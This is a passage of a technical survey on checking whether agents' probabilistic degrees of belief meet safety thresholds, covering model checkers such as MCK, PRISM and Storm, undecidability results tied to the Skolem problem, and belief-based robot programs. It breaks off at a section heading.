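The messages were up to 35 bits long, and the largest models had more than 5.7 × 10⁷³ states. Each extra bit multiplies the number of states by 128, but the running time doubled only about every four bits. The line Huang and colleagues fitted to their results gives about 23 minutes for the first property at 35 bits, on a desktop computer with 4 GB of memory. Whether a check is feasible therefore depends less on the number of states than on how regular the tables are. Checking probabilities took less than twice as long as checking knowledge alone.

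### What the agent remembers

All these results assume perfect recall. MCK can also compute beliefs under the clock semantics, where the agent has only the time and its latest signal. The choice of semantics can change whether a threshold is met.

The probability stays at 0.988 for a robot that remembers only its latest reading, no matter how many "clear" readings it gets. With θ = 0.99, that robot is never allowed to pass, whereas a robot with perfect recall may pass after the second "clear" reading.

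Forgetting can also make a requirement easier to satisfy. Take again the program that passes if the second reading is "clear", with θ = 0.95:

| What the robot remembers | Its degrees of belief when it passes | Belief requirement | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| both readings | 0.9988 or 0.826 | fails | 0.988 |
| only the second | 0.988 | holds | 0.988 |

The robot moves the same way and hits the same doors in both rows. The rows differ only in whether the modeller includes the first reading in the robot's local state. The forgetful robot's 0.988 is the average of the other robot's two degrees of belief, weighted by how often each occurs. So if a program uses only the latest reading and satisfies the requirement with perfect recall, it also satisfies it without perfect recall, but the table shows that the reverse isn't true. An engineer could make this program pass the check by deleting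 the robot's record of its first reading, without making anyone safer.

For a privacy requirement, perfect recall is the cautious assumption, because a curious diner may remember everything. A model of a robot should match what the robot stores, which may not be every reading. If the doorway robot's signal includes a count of its "clear" readings so far, the count and the time determine its degree of belief exactly. Under the clock semantics, this robot's degree of belief reaches 0.9988 after two "clear" readings, the same as with perfect recall.

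MCK doesn't compute probabilities for agents that don't know the time, because the modeller would have to settle how the moment is chosen, as in the ten coin tosses. For agents with no memory, Huang and Luo (2013), in *A logic of Probabilistic Knowledge and Strategy*, instead have the modeller specify a probability distribution over the states that look the same to the agent, which stays fixed over time. For the doorway, the modeller would have to enter the 0.988 rather than let the program derive it. This approach makes checking much easier. In one version of their logic, which covers knowledge, time and probability, the time needed to check a formula grows only polynomially with the size of the model and the formula.

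### Other tools, and choices without probabilities

PRISM is a widely used model checker for systems with random behaviour. Huang and colleagues explain that in 2011 it worked only with the prior over runs. To ask about an agent's beliefs, the user had to write a formula for one sequence of observations and condition on that sequence. Twenty readings at the door could require a million separate queries, whereas MCK covers all the sequences with one formula.

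Wan, Bentahar and Ben Hamza (2013) used PRISM to check statements about knowledge by translating both the model and the formula into a form it accepts, which avoids the need to build a new model checker. Their language, PCTLK, adds knowledge to an established language for statements such as "with probability at least 0.95, the robot reaches its charger". According to a later paper, *Verifying concurrent probabilistic systems using probabilistic-epistemic logic specifications*, PCTLK has one operator for knowledge and another for knowledge with a bound on its probability. That paper extends the translation to systems whose parts run concurrently.

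The 2013 translation and MCK's probabilistic mode cover only systems in which everything that isn't fixed is random. If a modeller leaves a choice open, MCK treats the options as equally likely. An input bit with no stated probability becomes a fair coin toss, and MCK would then calculate the 7/12 that Halpern and Tuttle's method does not give. MCK also treats starting states as equally likely, so if the modeller doesn't specify whether the door is clear, the prior of a clear door is 0.5. Adding a variable that splits blocked doors into glass, wood and steel makes four possible starting states and lowers that prior to 0.25.

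*Model Checking Probabilistic Epistemic Logic for Probabilistic Multiagent Systems* (Fu, Turrini and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool that leaves such choices open. A requirement must hold however the agents choose their actions, as long as each agent's choices depend only on what it can observe. No algorithm can check every such requirement if the choices may depend on the whole history of observations, so the tool covers only agents that choose based on their current observation. It represents each choice as a variable with value 0 or 1 and passes the resulting equations to a general-purpose solver.

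This takes a lot of computing time. The tool took 9 seconds to find the highest probability with which a robot can reach its goal in a two-robot grid with 52 states, and 90 minutes with 196 states. MCK could handle 10⁷³ states partly because it never had to search through possible strategies.

Fu and colleagues' language, PETL, also can't express the belief requirement directly. It has operators for knowledge and for the probability of future events, but none for an agent's degree of belief. One can ask how likely the robot is to know that the door is clear, but the answer is always zero. One can also ask whether the robot knows that "the door will be clear at the next step" has probability at least 0.95. The robot doesn't know this, because the probability is zero in the possible state where the door is blocked, just as the probability of heads is 0 or 1 once the coin has been tossed.

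PETL is more useful for finding out what information agents need. Fu and colleagues calculated the highest probability that both robots survive in a grid of two rows and five columns and the first always knows they are in different cells. The probability was zero when neither robot could detect the other, and 0.34 when each could tell whether they shared a cell. In a third version, each robot could tell only whether the other was within two steps. The probability was again zero when the first robot relied on its own information, but 0.62 when the two pooled their information.

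### Tools and logics since 2025

*Probabilistic Bisimulation for Parameterized Anonymity and Uniformity Verification* (Hong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves the protocol anonymous for any number of diners from three upwards. Its program, which took about five seconds on a laptop, solves small cases, guesses a pattern for all sizes, and then checks the pattern with an automated prover. The proof shows that what a diner hears has the same distribution whichever of the others paid, which settles the question for fair coins. With biased coins the distributions differ, and the method doesn't compute how confident a diner could become, so it can't decide whether that confidence stays within a cap of 0.6.

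Sampling is another way around the size problem. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (Ahmadian and Torfah, 2026) presents a logic for comparing runs and a tool, SVHYPER, that needs only to run the system many times. One of the logic's formulas groups runs by their output, averages some quantity over each group, and gives the lowest average. If the quantity is 1 when an action is safe and 0 otherwise, and "output" means everything the agent has observed, the result is the agent's lowest degree of belief that the action is safe.

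Ahmadian and Torfah tested the tool, SVHYPER, on password guessing, among other problems. With 10¹² possible passwords, the best single guess succeeds with probability 0.050. SVHYPER estimated 0.052, within its tolerance of 0.02, from 37 million samples in a little over five minutes.

That tolerance can hide rare violations of a threshold. Ahmadian and Torfah found that SVHYPER sometimes reported that a requirement held when an exact model checker found a rare violation. In the firing squad, Alice hears "No" in 0.45% of all runs, so a sampling tool with a tolerance of 0.02 could miss the one local state in which she fires while certain of failure. Sampling also becomes slow when the probability is close to the threshold. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, telling 0.99502 from 0.995 with 95% confidence takes about three billion samples, and only runs that match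 the diner's observations count as samples.

*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026) describes how Storm, another current model checker, handles agents that see only part of the state. Storm replaces the original system with one whose states are the agent's possible beliefs, then explores part of this new system to find how well the best strategy can do, for instance how likely it is to reach a goal. This is a different task from checking that an existing program always meets a belief threshold.

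In a model, a coin's bias or a sensor's error rate is usually estimated from data, and a small error can matter when a degree of belief is close to θ. Berthon and Katoen (2026), in *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, study how hard it is to check that a group of agents can meet a requirement even if the transition probabilities are somewhat off. Their agents have partial information and limited memory, and other agents may work against them.

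Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár, in *Reasoning About Probabilities, Actions, and Knowledge in Fuzzy Modal Logic*, offer a richer language for writing requirements. It can express that an agent gives probability at least 0.7 to something being true after a particular action, or to another agent knowing it. It also has graded thresholds. If the required probability is 0.7 and the agent's is 0.6, the strict statement is false but the graded one is true to degree 0.9. Graded thresholds therefore distinguish a near miss from Alice's certainty of failure, while a strict threshold treats the two alike. They also study whether a set of such requirements can be true together, and identify parts of the language for which a program can answer that question quickly. They don't provide a model checker, so a designer can't yet use the language to test a particular robot.

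## The agent that watches for ever: when no algorithm can decide

MCK checks a belief requirement at one chosen step at a time. A robot without a deadline raises a further question: if it watches for long enough, can it ever become confident enough to act? In temporal logic the question is

EF(Pr(p) > c),

where p is a basic fact such as "the door is clear", E means "in some run" and F means "at some time". Van der Meyden and Patra proved that no algorithm answers this correctly for every partially observed Markov chain when the agent has perfect recall.

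A program can still settle the case where the agent's degree of belief exceeds c at some step. It computes the possible degrees of belief at step 0, step 1, step 2 and so on until it finds one above c. If there is none, the program runs for ever, and nobody watching can tell whether the next step will find one.

The belief requirement has the same problem without a time limit. Suppose an agent acts at every step, "safe" means that p is false, and θ = 1 − c. The agent then violates the requirement exactly when its degree of belief in p exceeds c at some step. A program that could check the requirement for all time, on every chain, could therefore decide whether that belief ever exceeds c, which no program can do. A step-by-step search will eventually expose any design that violates the requirement, but no method can certify every design that satisfies it.

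### A doorway that keeps changing

The proof uses *probabilistic automata*, finite machines that read a string of letters and move between states at random, with probabilities that depend on the letter. Suppose a doorway starts blocked and there are two letters, "porter" and "delivery". A porter clears a blocked doorway with probability 1/2, and a delivery blocks a clear one with probability 1/2. If the doorway is clear with probability x, a porter changes that probability to (1 + x)/2 and a delivery changes it to x/2.

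| String | Probability that the doorway is clear |
|---|---|
| porter | 0.5 |
| porter, porter | 0.75 |
| porter, porter, delivery | 0.375 |
| porter, delivery, porter | 0.625 |
| five porters | 0.96875 |

An automaton *accepts* a string if it ends in one of the chosen states with probability above a fixed cut-off. If the chosen state is "clear" and the cut-off is 0.95, this automaton accepts five porters in a row. The *emptiness problem* is to decide whether a given automaton accepts at least one string. Azaria Paz (1971) and later Anne Condon and Richard Lipton (1989) showed that no algorithm solves it for every automaton.

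The doorway example suggests why the problem is so hard. In binary, 0.625 is 0.101. Each porter inserts a 1 directly after the point and each delivery inserts a 0, so the probability records the whole string, latest letter first. A machine with two states can therefore store an unlimited amount of information in its probabilities, and some undecidability proofs use this to simulate other computations.

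### Letters become observations

In an automaton somebody chooses the string. A Markov chain has nobody to choose, so van der Meyden and Patra let chance pick the letters and let the agent see them:

1. Each state of the chain pairs a state of the automaton with the latest letter. The doorway gives four states, such as "clear, porter".
2. At every step a new letter comes up. Each of the N letters has probability 1/N, whatever the current state, and the automaton's state then changes with the probabilities for that letter. The chain moves from "blocked, delivery" to "clear, porter" with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
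3. The agent's signal is the letter and nothing else.
4. The fact p is true in the pairs whose automaton state is one of the chosen ones.

Suppose a robot hears a porter, a delivery and another porter go by, but can't see the doorway. A porter and a delivery are equally likely in every state, so when the robot hears one, it learns which change to apply but nothing about what state the doorway was in before. Its degree of belief that the doorway is clear is therefore 0.625, the same as the automaton's probability.

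This works for every string. A particular sequence of m letters has prior probability 1/Nᵐ, and its joint probability with a given doorway state is 1/Nᵐ times the automaton's probability for that state. Conditioning on the sequence divides the joint probability by the prior, so 1/Nᵐ cancels and leaves the automaton's probability. (m leaves out the letter attached to the starting state, which changes nothing.) Every finite string also comes up in some run. The agent's degree of belief therefore exceeds c in some run exactly if the automaton accepts some string with cut-off c, so an algorithm for the agent's question would solve the emptiness problem.

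The chains don't have to be enormous. The smallest automata for which van der Meyden and Patra found a published undecidability result at the time had 25 states, and the chain needs one copy of each state per letter.

### Why the same question about knowledge is easy

A program can always determine whether the robot can ever *know* that the doorway is clear. It only has to track which states the robot considers possible. At the start, the doorway can only be blocked, and deliveries leave it that way. After the first porter, it could be clear or blocked, and no later letter rules out either. "Clear" is therefore never the only possible state, so the robot never knows that the doorway is clear.

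A chain with n states has fewer than 2ⁿ such nonempty sets, so a program can explore them all. Van der Meyden and Shilov proved in 1999 that model checking for knowledge and time is decidable under perfect recall, for a language that can express much more than this one question. Degrees of belief, however, may never repeat, and the doorway example alone produces infinitely many.

### An agent that remembers only the time

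Under the clock semantics, an agent has only the time and its latest signal, so it forgets the string and the proof no longer works. A different obstacle appears with a blind agent, whose signal never changes. Its degree of belief in p at step n is the prior probability that p is true at step n, and these probabilities follow a *linear recurrence*, a rule that computes each term of a sequence as a fixed weighted sum of the few terms before it.

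Ouaknine (2026), in *The Skolem Problem*, gives this example of a linear recurrence:

u(n+3) = −2u(n+2) + 3u(n+1) + 10u(n), starting with 1, 16, 12.

The next terms are 34, 128, −34, 792, −406 and 2848. The *Skolem problem*, which dates from 1934, is to decide from the rule and the starting terms whether any term is zero. The terms here generally get larger but keep changing sign irregularly, so a zero much later isn't obviously impossible. When the terms are divided by 5, the remainders are 1, 1, 2, 4, 3, 1, 2, 4, 3, and from the second term on the block 1, 2, 4, 3 repeats for ever. No term is divisible by 5, so no term is zero.

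A chain can't have negative probabilities, but it can have probabilities below some fixed number. Start with four states and make every move equally likely, so that each state always has probability 1/4. By tilting the starting and transition probabilities slightly, one can make the blind agent's degree of belief in p at step n equal to

1/4 + δ × εⁿ × u(n),

where δ and ε are small positive numbers. The agent's degree of belief is then exactly 1/4 when u(n) is zero, and above 1/4 when u(n) is positive. Akshay, Antonopoulos, Ouaknine and Worrell showed in 2015 how to translate any such problem about integers into one about a Markov chain and a constant c. An algorithm that could always tell whether a blind agent's belief ever equals c would therefore solve the Skolem problem.

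Designers are more likely to ask whether belief ever exceeds c. That corresponds to the *positivity problem*, the problem of deciding whether a sequence ever drops below zero (or, with the signs reversed, rises above it). This is at least as hard as deciding whether a sequence ever reaches zero, because if the integers u(n) follow a linear recurrence, so do the integers u(n)² − 1, which are negative exactly when u(n) is zero.

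Perfect recall doesn't help a blind agent, since it has nothing to remember. The two semantics therefore agree about it.

### The Skolem problem in late 2026

The problem is still open. Ouaknine quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who in 2007 called it "faintly outrageous" that the problem was unsolved. *Positivity Proofs for Third-Order Holonomic Sequences via Differences Scaled by Rational Functions* (Hagihara, November 2026) describes it as open, along with a positivity problem for a wider class of sequences. So there is a proof that no algorithm exists for perfect recall, but nobody knows whether one exists for these simple questions under the clock semantics.

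Results from the 1980s give algorithms for recurrences that use up to four earlier terms, if all the numbers are real. *Completing the picture for the Skolem Problem on order-4 linear recurrence sequences* (Bacik, 2025) covers the remaining recurrences that use four. No one has an algorithm for recurrences that use five, even when all the numbers are integers.

For longer recurrences, Bacik (2026), in *Twisted Rational Zeros and Local-Global Principles for Linear Recurrence Sequences*, describes a method for *simple* sequences, a class that includes Ouaknine's example. It searches for a zero and, in parallel, for a number m that never divides a term, as 5 did above. An extra step deals with zeros that appear when the sequence is continued backwards. Any answer the method gives is correct, and only the guarantee that it always stops depends on two unproved conjectures in number theory. An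 engineer could therefore use it today, at the risk that it runs for ever.

*Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem* (Luca, Ouaknine and Worrell, 2026) covers all integer sequences, but its argument needs a strengthened form of Cramér's conjecture about the gaps between prime numbers. If that stronger conjecture is true, any zero must come before a certain bound, and a program could check every term before it. This would settle the question in theory, but the program would be unusable because the bound for Ouaknine's short example has more than 10¹⁹² digits.

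### Thresholds away from the limit

In the four-state chain, the agent's degree of belief approaches 1/4. If c is 0.26, the question is easy, because after some step the belief stays within 0.01 of 1/4, and a program only has to check the steps before that. The difficulty arises only when c equals the limit.

Beauquier, Rabinovich and Slissenko proved a general result of this kind in 2006, for a logic that describes time and prior probabilities but not agents' beliefs. For any formula with a threshold and any ε above zero, one can compute a set of thresholds, with total length at most ε, such that an algorithm decides the formula for every rational threshold outside the set. If a designer's θ falls inside the set, a slightly different θ will usually work. But a system's symmetry can put a threshold exactly on a limit. For the dining cryptographers with fair coins, for example, 0.5 is both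 a natural cap and a value that beliefs take.

Van der Meyden and Patra used this result to decide some questions about belief under the clock semantics. They also showed that two restrictions in the logic are necessary. One bars formulas from ranging over sets of times inside a probability. Without it, formulas could describe everything an agent has observed so far, and the problem would become undecidable again, as it is with perfect recall.

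The other restriction bars products of probabilities at different times. Van der Meyden and Patra built a four-state chain in which one weighted sum of the state probabilities equals (1/2)ᵗ at step t and another equals t × (1/2)ᵗ. Multiplying such sums together turns any polynomial equation in whole numbers, such as s² = 2t² + 1, into a statement about this chain. Yuri Matiyasevich had shown that no algorithm can tell which of these equations have solutions. The chain stays the same and only the formula varies, so limiting the size of the system doesn't make the problem decidable. Even adding two conditional probabilities produces such products once the denominators are cleared.

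### What a program can still decide

With a time limit, MCK's method always gives an answer in principle, because there are only finitely many observation sequences. A long limit can still require a lot of computation. Ouaknine notes that finding a zero among the first B terms of a recurrence is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. B may be far larger than the number of digits needed to write it, as a limit of a million steps takes only 20 binary digits.

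Huang and Kwiatkowska (2016), in *Model Checking Probabilistic Knowledge*, found a decidable case with perfect recall and no time limit. The facts must be what they call *resource propositions*, which have the same truth value in every starting state and change at most once in a run. An example is whether a fuel tank that can't be refilled has run dry. The formula may require that one particular agent's degree of belief in such a fact get arbitrarily close to 1 (or to 0), but it can't use a fixed threshold such as 0.95. Their main example is fault diagnosis, where the observer's degree of belief that a failure has occurred must eventually get arbitrarily close to 1 once it has.

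Suppose a pump fails with probability 0.01 each hour and never recovers, and the observer receives no signal. After n hours the observer assigns probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ to the pump having failed. This probability passes 0.95 after 299 hours and approaches 1, although the observer never knows that the pump has failed. A program that tracked only the possible states would always list "still working" among them, and would wrongly output that the observer stays in doubt.

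Huang and Kwiatkowska's algorithm therefore also searches for a group of possible states that probability can't leave. "Still working" isn't such a group, because 1% of its probability leaves every hour. If one pump in ten were of a type that never fails, "working and of that type" would be such a group, and the observer's belief that the pump has failed would level off at 0.9.

The check is PSPACE-complete, so the memory it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but the time may grow exponentially. Ordinary checks of linear-time requirements that don't involve knowledge or belief are also PSPACE-complete. The doorway with the porter doesn't qualify, because it can be cleared and blocked again any number of times. Huang and Kwiatkowska thought the question was probably undecidable for unrestricted facts, because a closely related problem about probabilistic automata is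 undecidable.

A positive answer is strong, because the agent's belief then passes every θ below 1 in every run the requirement covers. A negative answer may mean little, because "every run" includes runs with probability zero, such as one in which the sensor reads "clear" for ever at a blocked door. The robot with the unreliable sensor would fail a diagnosis requirement for that reason alone.

### Settling one system

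Undecidability means that no algorithm works for every chain, but a particular chain may still be easy. The robot at its unchanging door passes the 0.99 threshold after two "clear" readings, so a step-by-step search finds the answer almost at once. If a robot's battery lasts 500 steps, the search only has to cover those steps.

A proof that an agent will never become confident enough must cover all time, but it can be short. Suppose that in the porter's doorway example, a clear doorway becomes blocked with probability 0.1 even when a porter comes. A porter now changes the robot's degree of belief that the doorway is clear from x to 0.9x + 0.5(1 − x) = 0.5 + 0.4x, and a delivery still halves it. If x is at most 5/6, then 0.5 + 0.4x is also at most 5/6. The robot's degree of belief starts at zero, so it never exceeds 5/6, and with θ = 0.95 the robot is never allowed to pass.

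Programs can search for bounds like this one, but every such program must miss some of the chains in which the agent stays below the threshold. If a program could find a proof for all of them, running it alongside the step-by-step search would decide every case, which van der Meyden and Patra's theorem rules out.

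## The coffee robot: thresholds written into programs

Model checkers such as MCK compare an agent's degree of belief with θ from outside, whatever program the agent runs. A designer can also write the comparison into the program. The robot at the door would then follow an instruction such as "while the probability that the door is clear is below 0.99, look again; then pass", and would have to calculate that probability while it runs.

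### Listening for tigers

*Probabilistic Knowledge-Based Programs* (Lang and Zanuttini, 2015) defines a language for such instructions. A program combines actions using "if" and "while", and every condition compares probabilities. Conditions can also add and multiply probabilities, so a program can test whether one fact is at least twice as likely as another.

In their example, an agent faces five doors. Two hide tigers and one of the other three hides a princess, with all arrangements equally likely. The agent can listen at doors 1 to 4. A tiger behind the door roars with probability 0.5, and a door without a tiger is always silent. The program is:

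1. Listen once at each of doors 1 to 4.
2. While every door has a probability above 0.1 of hiding a tiger, repeat step 3.
3. Pick the door with the lowest probability and listen there. If its probability is now 0.1 or less, open it.

This is a threshold of 0.9 on "there is no tiger behind this door". One run goes as follows:

| Listen at | Result | Door 1 | Door 2 | Door 3 | Door 4 | Door 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
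| (start) | | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| door 1 | silence | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| door 2 | silence | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| door 3 | roar | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| door 4 | silence | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| door 1 | silence | 0.11 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| door 1 | silence | 0.06 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

The first silence lowers the probability of a tiger behind door 1 to (0.4 × 0.5)/(0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6) = 0.25. Silence at door 4 later raises it from 0.17 to 0.20, because there are two tigers and a tiger is now less likely to be behind door 4. After the last silence, the agent opens door 1.

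The published program sometimes ends without opening a door. If the agent hears roars at two of the first four doors, it knows where both tigers are, so the probability of a tiger behind any other door is 0. The condition in step 2 then fails at once and the program ends. Both tigers are behind the first four doors with probability 0.6, and both roar with probability 0.25, so this happens in 15% of runs. A second roar inside the loop ends the program in the same way. Opening the door after the loop, instead of inside it, would fix this. The action rate would reveal the fault, but a belief requirement wouldn't, because an agent that opens no door satisfies it.

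### Short programs and expensive tests

Policies are usually written as trees or finite-state machines that branch directly on observations, which lets the agent find its next action quickly. Lang and Zanuttini proved, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that some short programs in their language have no short equivalent of this kind.

The proof encodes a logic puzzle in the environment. The agent must find values for m variables that make a formula true, or establish that there are none. The program reads the formula piece by piece, then tests for each variable whether "the formula is true and this variable is true" has a probability above zero, and sets the variable accordingly. A short policy that made each decision quickly would solve such puzzles quickly, which computer scientists generally believe is impossible.

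The tests in this proof only check whether a probability is above zero, so the saving comes from reasoning about what is possible and doesn't require a threshold like 0.9. In *Knowledge-Based Programs as Succinct Policies for Partially Observable Domains*, Zanuttini, Lang and colleagues (2020) found the same exponential saving for programs that test only knowledge.

The program is short because the agent does the difficult computation when it evaluates a test, which in the worst case means adding up the probabilities of exponentially many states. Lang and Zanuttini suggest such programs for systems that have time for this computation, such as the Mars rover Curiosity, which moves at about 150 metres an hour. They also intend them for military and space missions, where experts may want to write the policy themselves and have software verify it.

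The verification problem is to decide whether a program's expected reward over a given number of steps reaches a given value. An algorithm can go through the possible sequences of observations one at a time and keep a running total, so it needs only a polynomial amount of memory, though possibly exponential time. Verification is already this hard for simpler kinds of policy.

### Noisy movement and 100,000 samples

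The tiger example has few states, but a robot's position is continuous, and its wheels are as unreliable as its sensors. *ALLEGRO* (Belle and Levesque, 2015) presented a programming language for this situation. Its programs, called *belief programs*, can have conditions that refer to the robot's degrees of belief and its expected value for a quantity.

In their example, a robot wants to be between 2 and 6 units from a wall. At first it considers every distance from 2 to 12 equally likely. Its sonar readings have a standard deviation of 4 around the true distance, and its movements have a standard deviation of 1 around the intended length. The program has one loop inside another:

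- Until the robot is more than 80% confident that it is between 2 and 6 units away, repeat the next two steps.
- Use the sonar until the robot is more than 80% confident that the distance is within 0.4 of its expected value.
- Move by the difference between the expected distance and 4.

In the run that Belle and Levesque print, the robot reads 4.1 and 3.4, moves forward by 1, reads 3.9 and 4.2, and stops with a confidence of 0.809. However, the run can't have used the printed margin of 0.4, because the robot would need about 160 readings from a sonar this inaccurate to locate the wall that precisely.

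ALLEGRO approximates the robot's beliefs with many samples, each with a possible distance and a weight. After a sonar reading, ALLEGRO multiplies each sample's weight by the probability of that reading at that sample's distance. When the robot moves, ALLEGRO shifts each sample's distance by a separately drawn random amount. The degree of belief in a fact is the share of the total weight belonging to samples in which the fact is true.

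An earlier system by the same researchers, PREGO, traced every question back to the starting situation. In a test with 50 past actions, PREGO's running time grew exponentially with the number of questions, while extra questions added almost no time for ALLEGRO. ALLEGRO also handled sequences of 500 actions, taking constant time per action, while PREGO ran out of memory on these. The experiments used 100,000 samples and measured running time, but didn't compare the computed beliefs with exact ones.

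### Sampling error near θ

Belle and Levesque proved that the computed values converge to the correct ones as the number of samples grows without limit. With finitely many samples, a test can give the wrong result when the correct value is close to θ.

For a degree of belief near 0.8, 100,000 equally weighted samples give a standard error of about 0.0013, so a computed value of 0.809 is safely above 0.8. But if the correct value is 0.799, the test wrongly passes about one time in five. A loop that repeats the test until it passes makes this error more likely. If the robot drew new samples for each of ten tests while its correct degree of belief stayed at 0.799, it would pass at least one with probability 0.91.

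The error also grows as the robot learns. After 160 sonar readings at one spot, most samples are far from the likely distance and have almost no weight, so the 100,000 samples are only about as good as 11,000 equally weighted ones. For five independent quantities measured that precisely, the equivalent number is below two. Robotics software usually corrects for this by dropping low-weight samples and duplicating high-weight ones, but ALLEGRO's published definition doesn't include this step.

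The samples can also miss rare dangers. If a fault has a prior probability of one in 100,000, there is a 37% chance that none of the samples contains it. If none does, the robot would compute the probability of a fault as exactly 0, and no later reading could change that.

A designer can allow for ordinary sampling error by requiring a margin above θ. A margin of three standard errors would raise the threshold in the example from 0.8 to about 0.804. A margin doesn't help with a possibility that is missing from the samples.

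### Will the robot ever be sure it has arrived?

A belief program can also be subject to a requirement. *Verifying Belief-Based Programs via Symbolic Dynamic Programming* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a robot on a line that is looking for coffee at position 2. The robot is certain that it starts at 0, although the model also allows it to start anywhere to the left of 0. Moving east takes it one unit with probability 0.8 and two units with probability 0.2. Its sensor detects without error whether the coffee is at the robot's current position. Until the robot is certain that it is at 2, the program has it either move east or use the sensor, without specifying which.

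The robot's chance of ever becoming certain that it has arrived must be at most 0.1. This requirement involves two kinds of probability. The 0.1 describes how the world and the program behave together, while "certain" describes the robot's degree of belief.

The method of Liu and colleagues calculates the highest chance that any strategy can achieve within zero steps, one step, two steps and so on. It is symbolic, meaning that a formula such as "the robot starts to the left of 0" stands for infinitely many cases. The chance is zero within zero steps or one. Within two, a robot that really starts at 0 can move, use its sensor and find the coffee with probability 0.2. Since 0.2 is more than 0.1, the program violates the requirement.

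The method can refute a bound in this way but can't confirm one. If it finds no violation within the chosen number of steps, it returns "unknown". In this example the true maximum is easy to find by hand. If the first sensor reading is negative, the robot knows that it is at 1, and a second move takes it to 2 with probability 0.8. The total is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84. No strategy does better, because a robot that has passed the coffee can't go back. So a bound of 0.85 is correct, but the method would never confirm it.

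The implementation reached four steps and ran out of memory at five, on a computer with 8 GB. For four steps, the basic version took half a second and stored 1,806 value functions. A version that merged equivalent formulas stored only 132, but took 328 seconds.

Liu and Lakemeyer (2025), in *A Framework for Belief-based Programs and Their Verification*, mapped out which cases an algorithm can always decide:

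| Number of steps | Probabilities of outcomes | Effects of actions | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| unlimited | may depend on the state | don't depend on the state | no |
| unlimited | don't depend on the state | may depend on the state | no |
| unlimited | don't depend on the state | don't depend on the state | open |
| limited | may depend on the state | may depend on the state | yes |

The proofs of the two negative results use probabilistic automata, as van der Meyden and Patra's proof did. The second result holds even for robots without sensors, since a sensor is useful only if its readings depend on the state. Liu and Lakemeyer suspect that programs in the open case can't imitate every probabilistic automaton, so the same proof may not work in that case.

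In the decidable case, one probability bound may not contain another. The robot still has infinitely many possible starting positions. For a requirement about two steps, Liu and Lakemeyer sort these into three groups: 0, −1 and everything further left. Each group gives a finite model that existing tools such as PRISM and Storm can check.

They also show why a lower bound is harder to satisfy than it looks. In their version, each move covers one or two units with equal probability. If a robot starts at 0, moves and then uses its sensor, it becomes certain with probability 0.5. But the program violates the requirement "certain within two steps with probability at least 0.5", because a requirement must hold for every strategy the program allows, including using the sensor forever without moving.

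### Certain and wrong

An earlier version of the robot, in Liu and Lakemeyer's *On the Verification of Belief Programs* (2022), mistakenly becomes certain. Its sensor detects coffee with probability 0.8 at position 2 and wrongly reports it with probability 0.1 one unit away, but the robot's own model treats the sensor as perfect. The robot is at position 0 but assigns equal probability to positions 0 and 1. Each move is equally likely to take it one unit or leave it in place.

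The robot moves once and then uses its sensor. With probability 0.5 it is now at 1, where the sensor wrongly reports coffee with probability 0.1. In the robot's model, the sensor can report coffee only at 2, so after such a report the robot becomes certain that it is at 2. The chance that it becomes certain within two steps is therefore 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and it is wrong whenever this happens.

The requirement in the 2022 paper concerns only this 0.05, not whether the robot is right. The paper's language for requirements can describe the robot's beliefs but not its actual position, so it can't express the requirement that the robot be both certain and correct. A designer who wants a safe robot needs a requirement about the coffee as well as the robot's belief.

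### Inside the program or outside it

A threshold in a specification applies to any agent, including one that calculates nothing. The agents in the fire-alarm example meet a belief requirement with θ = 0.999 simply by acting at 12 seconds. The robot at the door could also do without probabilities. With a prior of 0.9 and θ = 0.99, its degree of belief reaches the threshold exactly when

2.25 × ("clear" readings) − 2.89 × ("blocked" readings) ≥ 2.40.

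A designer can work this out in advance and give the robot two counters. The counters are fast, but they are right only for this prior and this θ. If the prior changes to 0.5, the designer has to work out a new rule for the counters, whereas a robot that calculates its own belief needs only the new prior. Zanuttini and colleagues point out that an exploring robot could likewise receive a short knowledge-based program and expand it into an explicit policy before acting. They treat their programs as instructions to execute, whereas other researchers treat similar programs as specifications and look for concrete programs that satisfy them.

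A threshold inside the program depends on that calculation being right. *Programming and Reasoning in Partially Observable Probabilistic Environments* (2025) proves that a program that updates a belief as it runs ends with calibrated probabilities if the starting state is distributed according to the initial belief and the program's model of the environment is accurate. The robot at the door with the wrong prior violates the first assumption, and the coffee robot with the unreliable sensor violates the second, but both still pass their own threshold tests.

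Software agents can make the same mistake. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) considers an agent that applies the same redaction tool twice to one file. If the tool fails with probability p, a checker that assumes independence calculates the chance that both attempts fail as p². When p = 0.05, the result is 0.0025, which satisfies θ = 0.99, but the true chance may still be 0.05. The paper's method makes no assumption about how such failures are related, so it has to allow for a 0.05 chance that both attempts fail.

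To check a program that tests an agent's beliefs, a verifier therefore needs one model of the world and another of what the agent assumes about it. The 2022 framework lets the two models differ in any respect. Liu and Lakemeyer's 2025 version requires them to agree on how actions and sensors work, because otherwise the agent may get a reading to which its own model assigns probability zero, and conditioning on that reading would mean dividing by zero.

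A wrong starting position can still cause this. Suppose the 2023 robot actually starts at −1, moves one unit at a time and uses its sensor after each move. After the first negative reading, it is certain that it is at 1, and after the second, it is certain that it is at 3. The third move takes it to the coffee, and the sensor gives a reading to which the robot assigns probability zero. A program with a threshold needs an instruction for that case, such as stopping to ask for help.

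## Robots that see imperfectly: thresholds as motion constraints and shields

The coffee robot moved along a line in whole steps. A robot in a real building can only estimate its position, and it must avoid walls and people. Roboticists apply probability thresholds to such robots either by writing them into the requirements that a motion planner must satisfy or by putting a filter, called a shield, between a finished controller and the motors.

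### Requirements about belief

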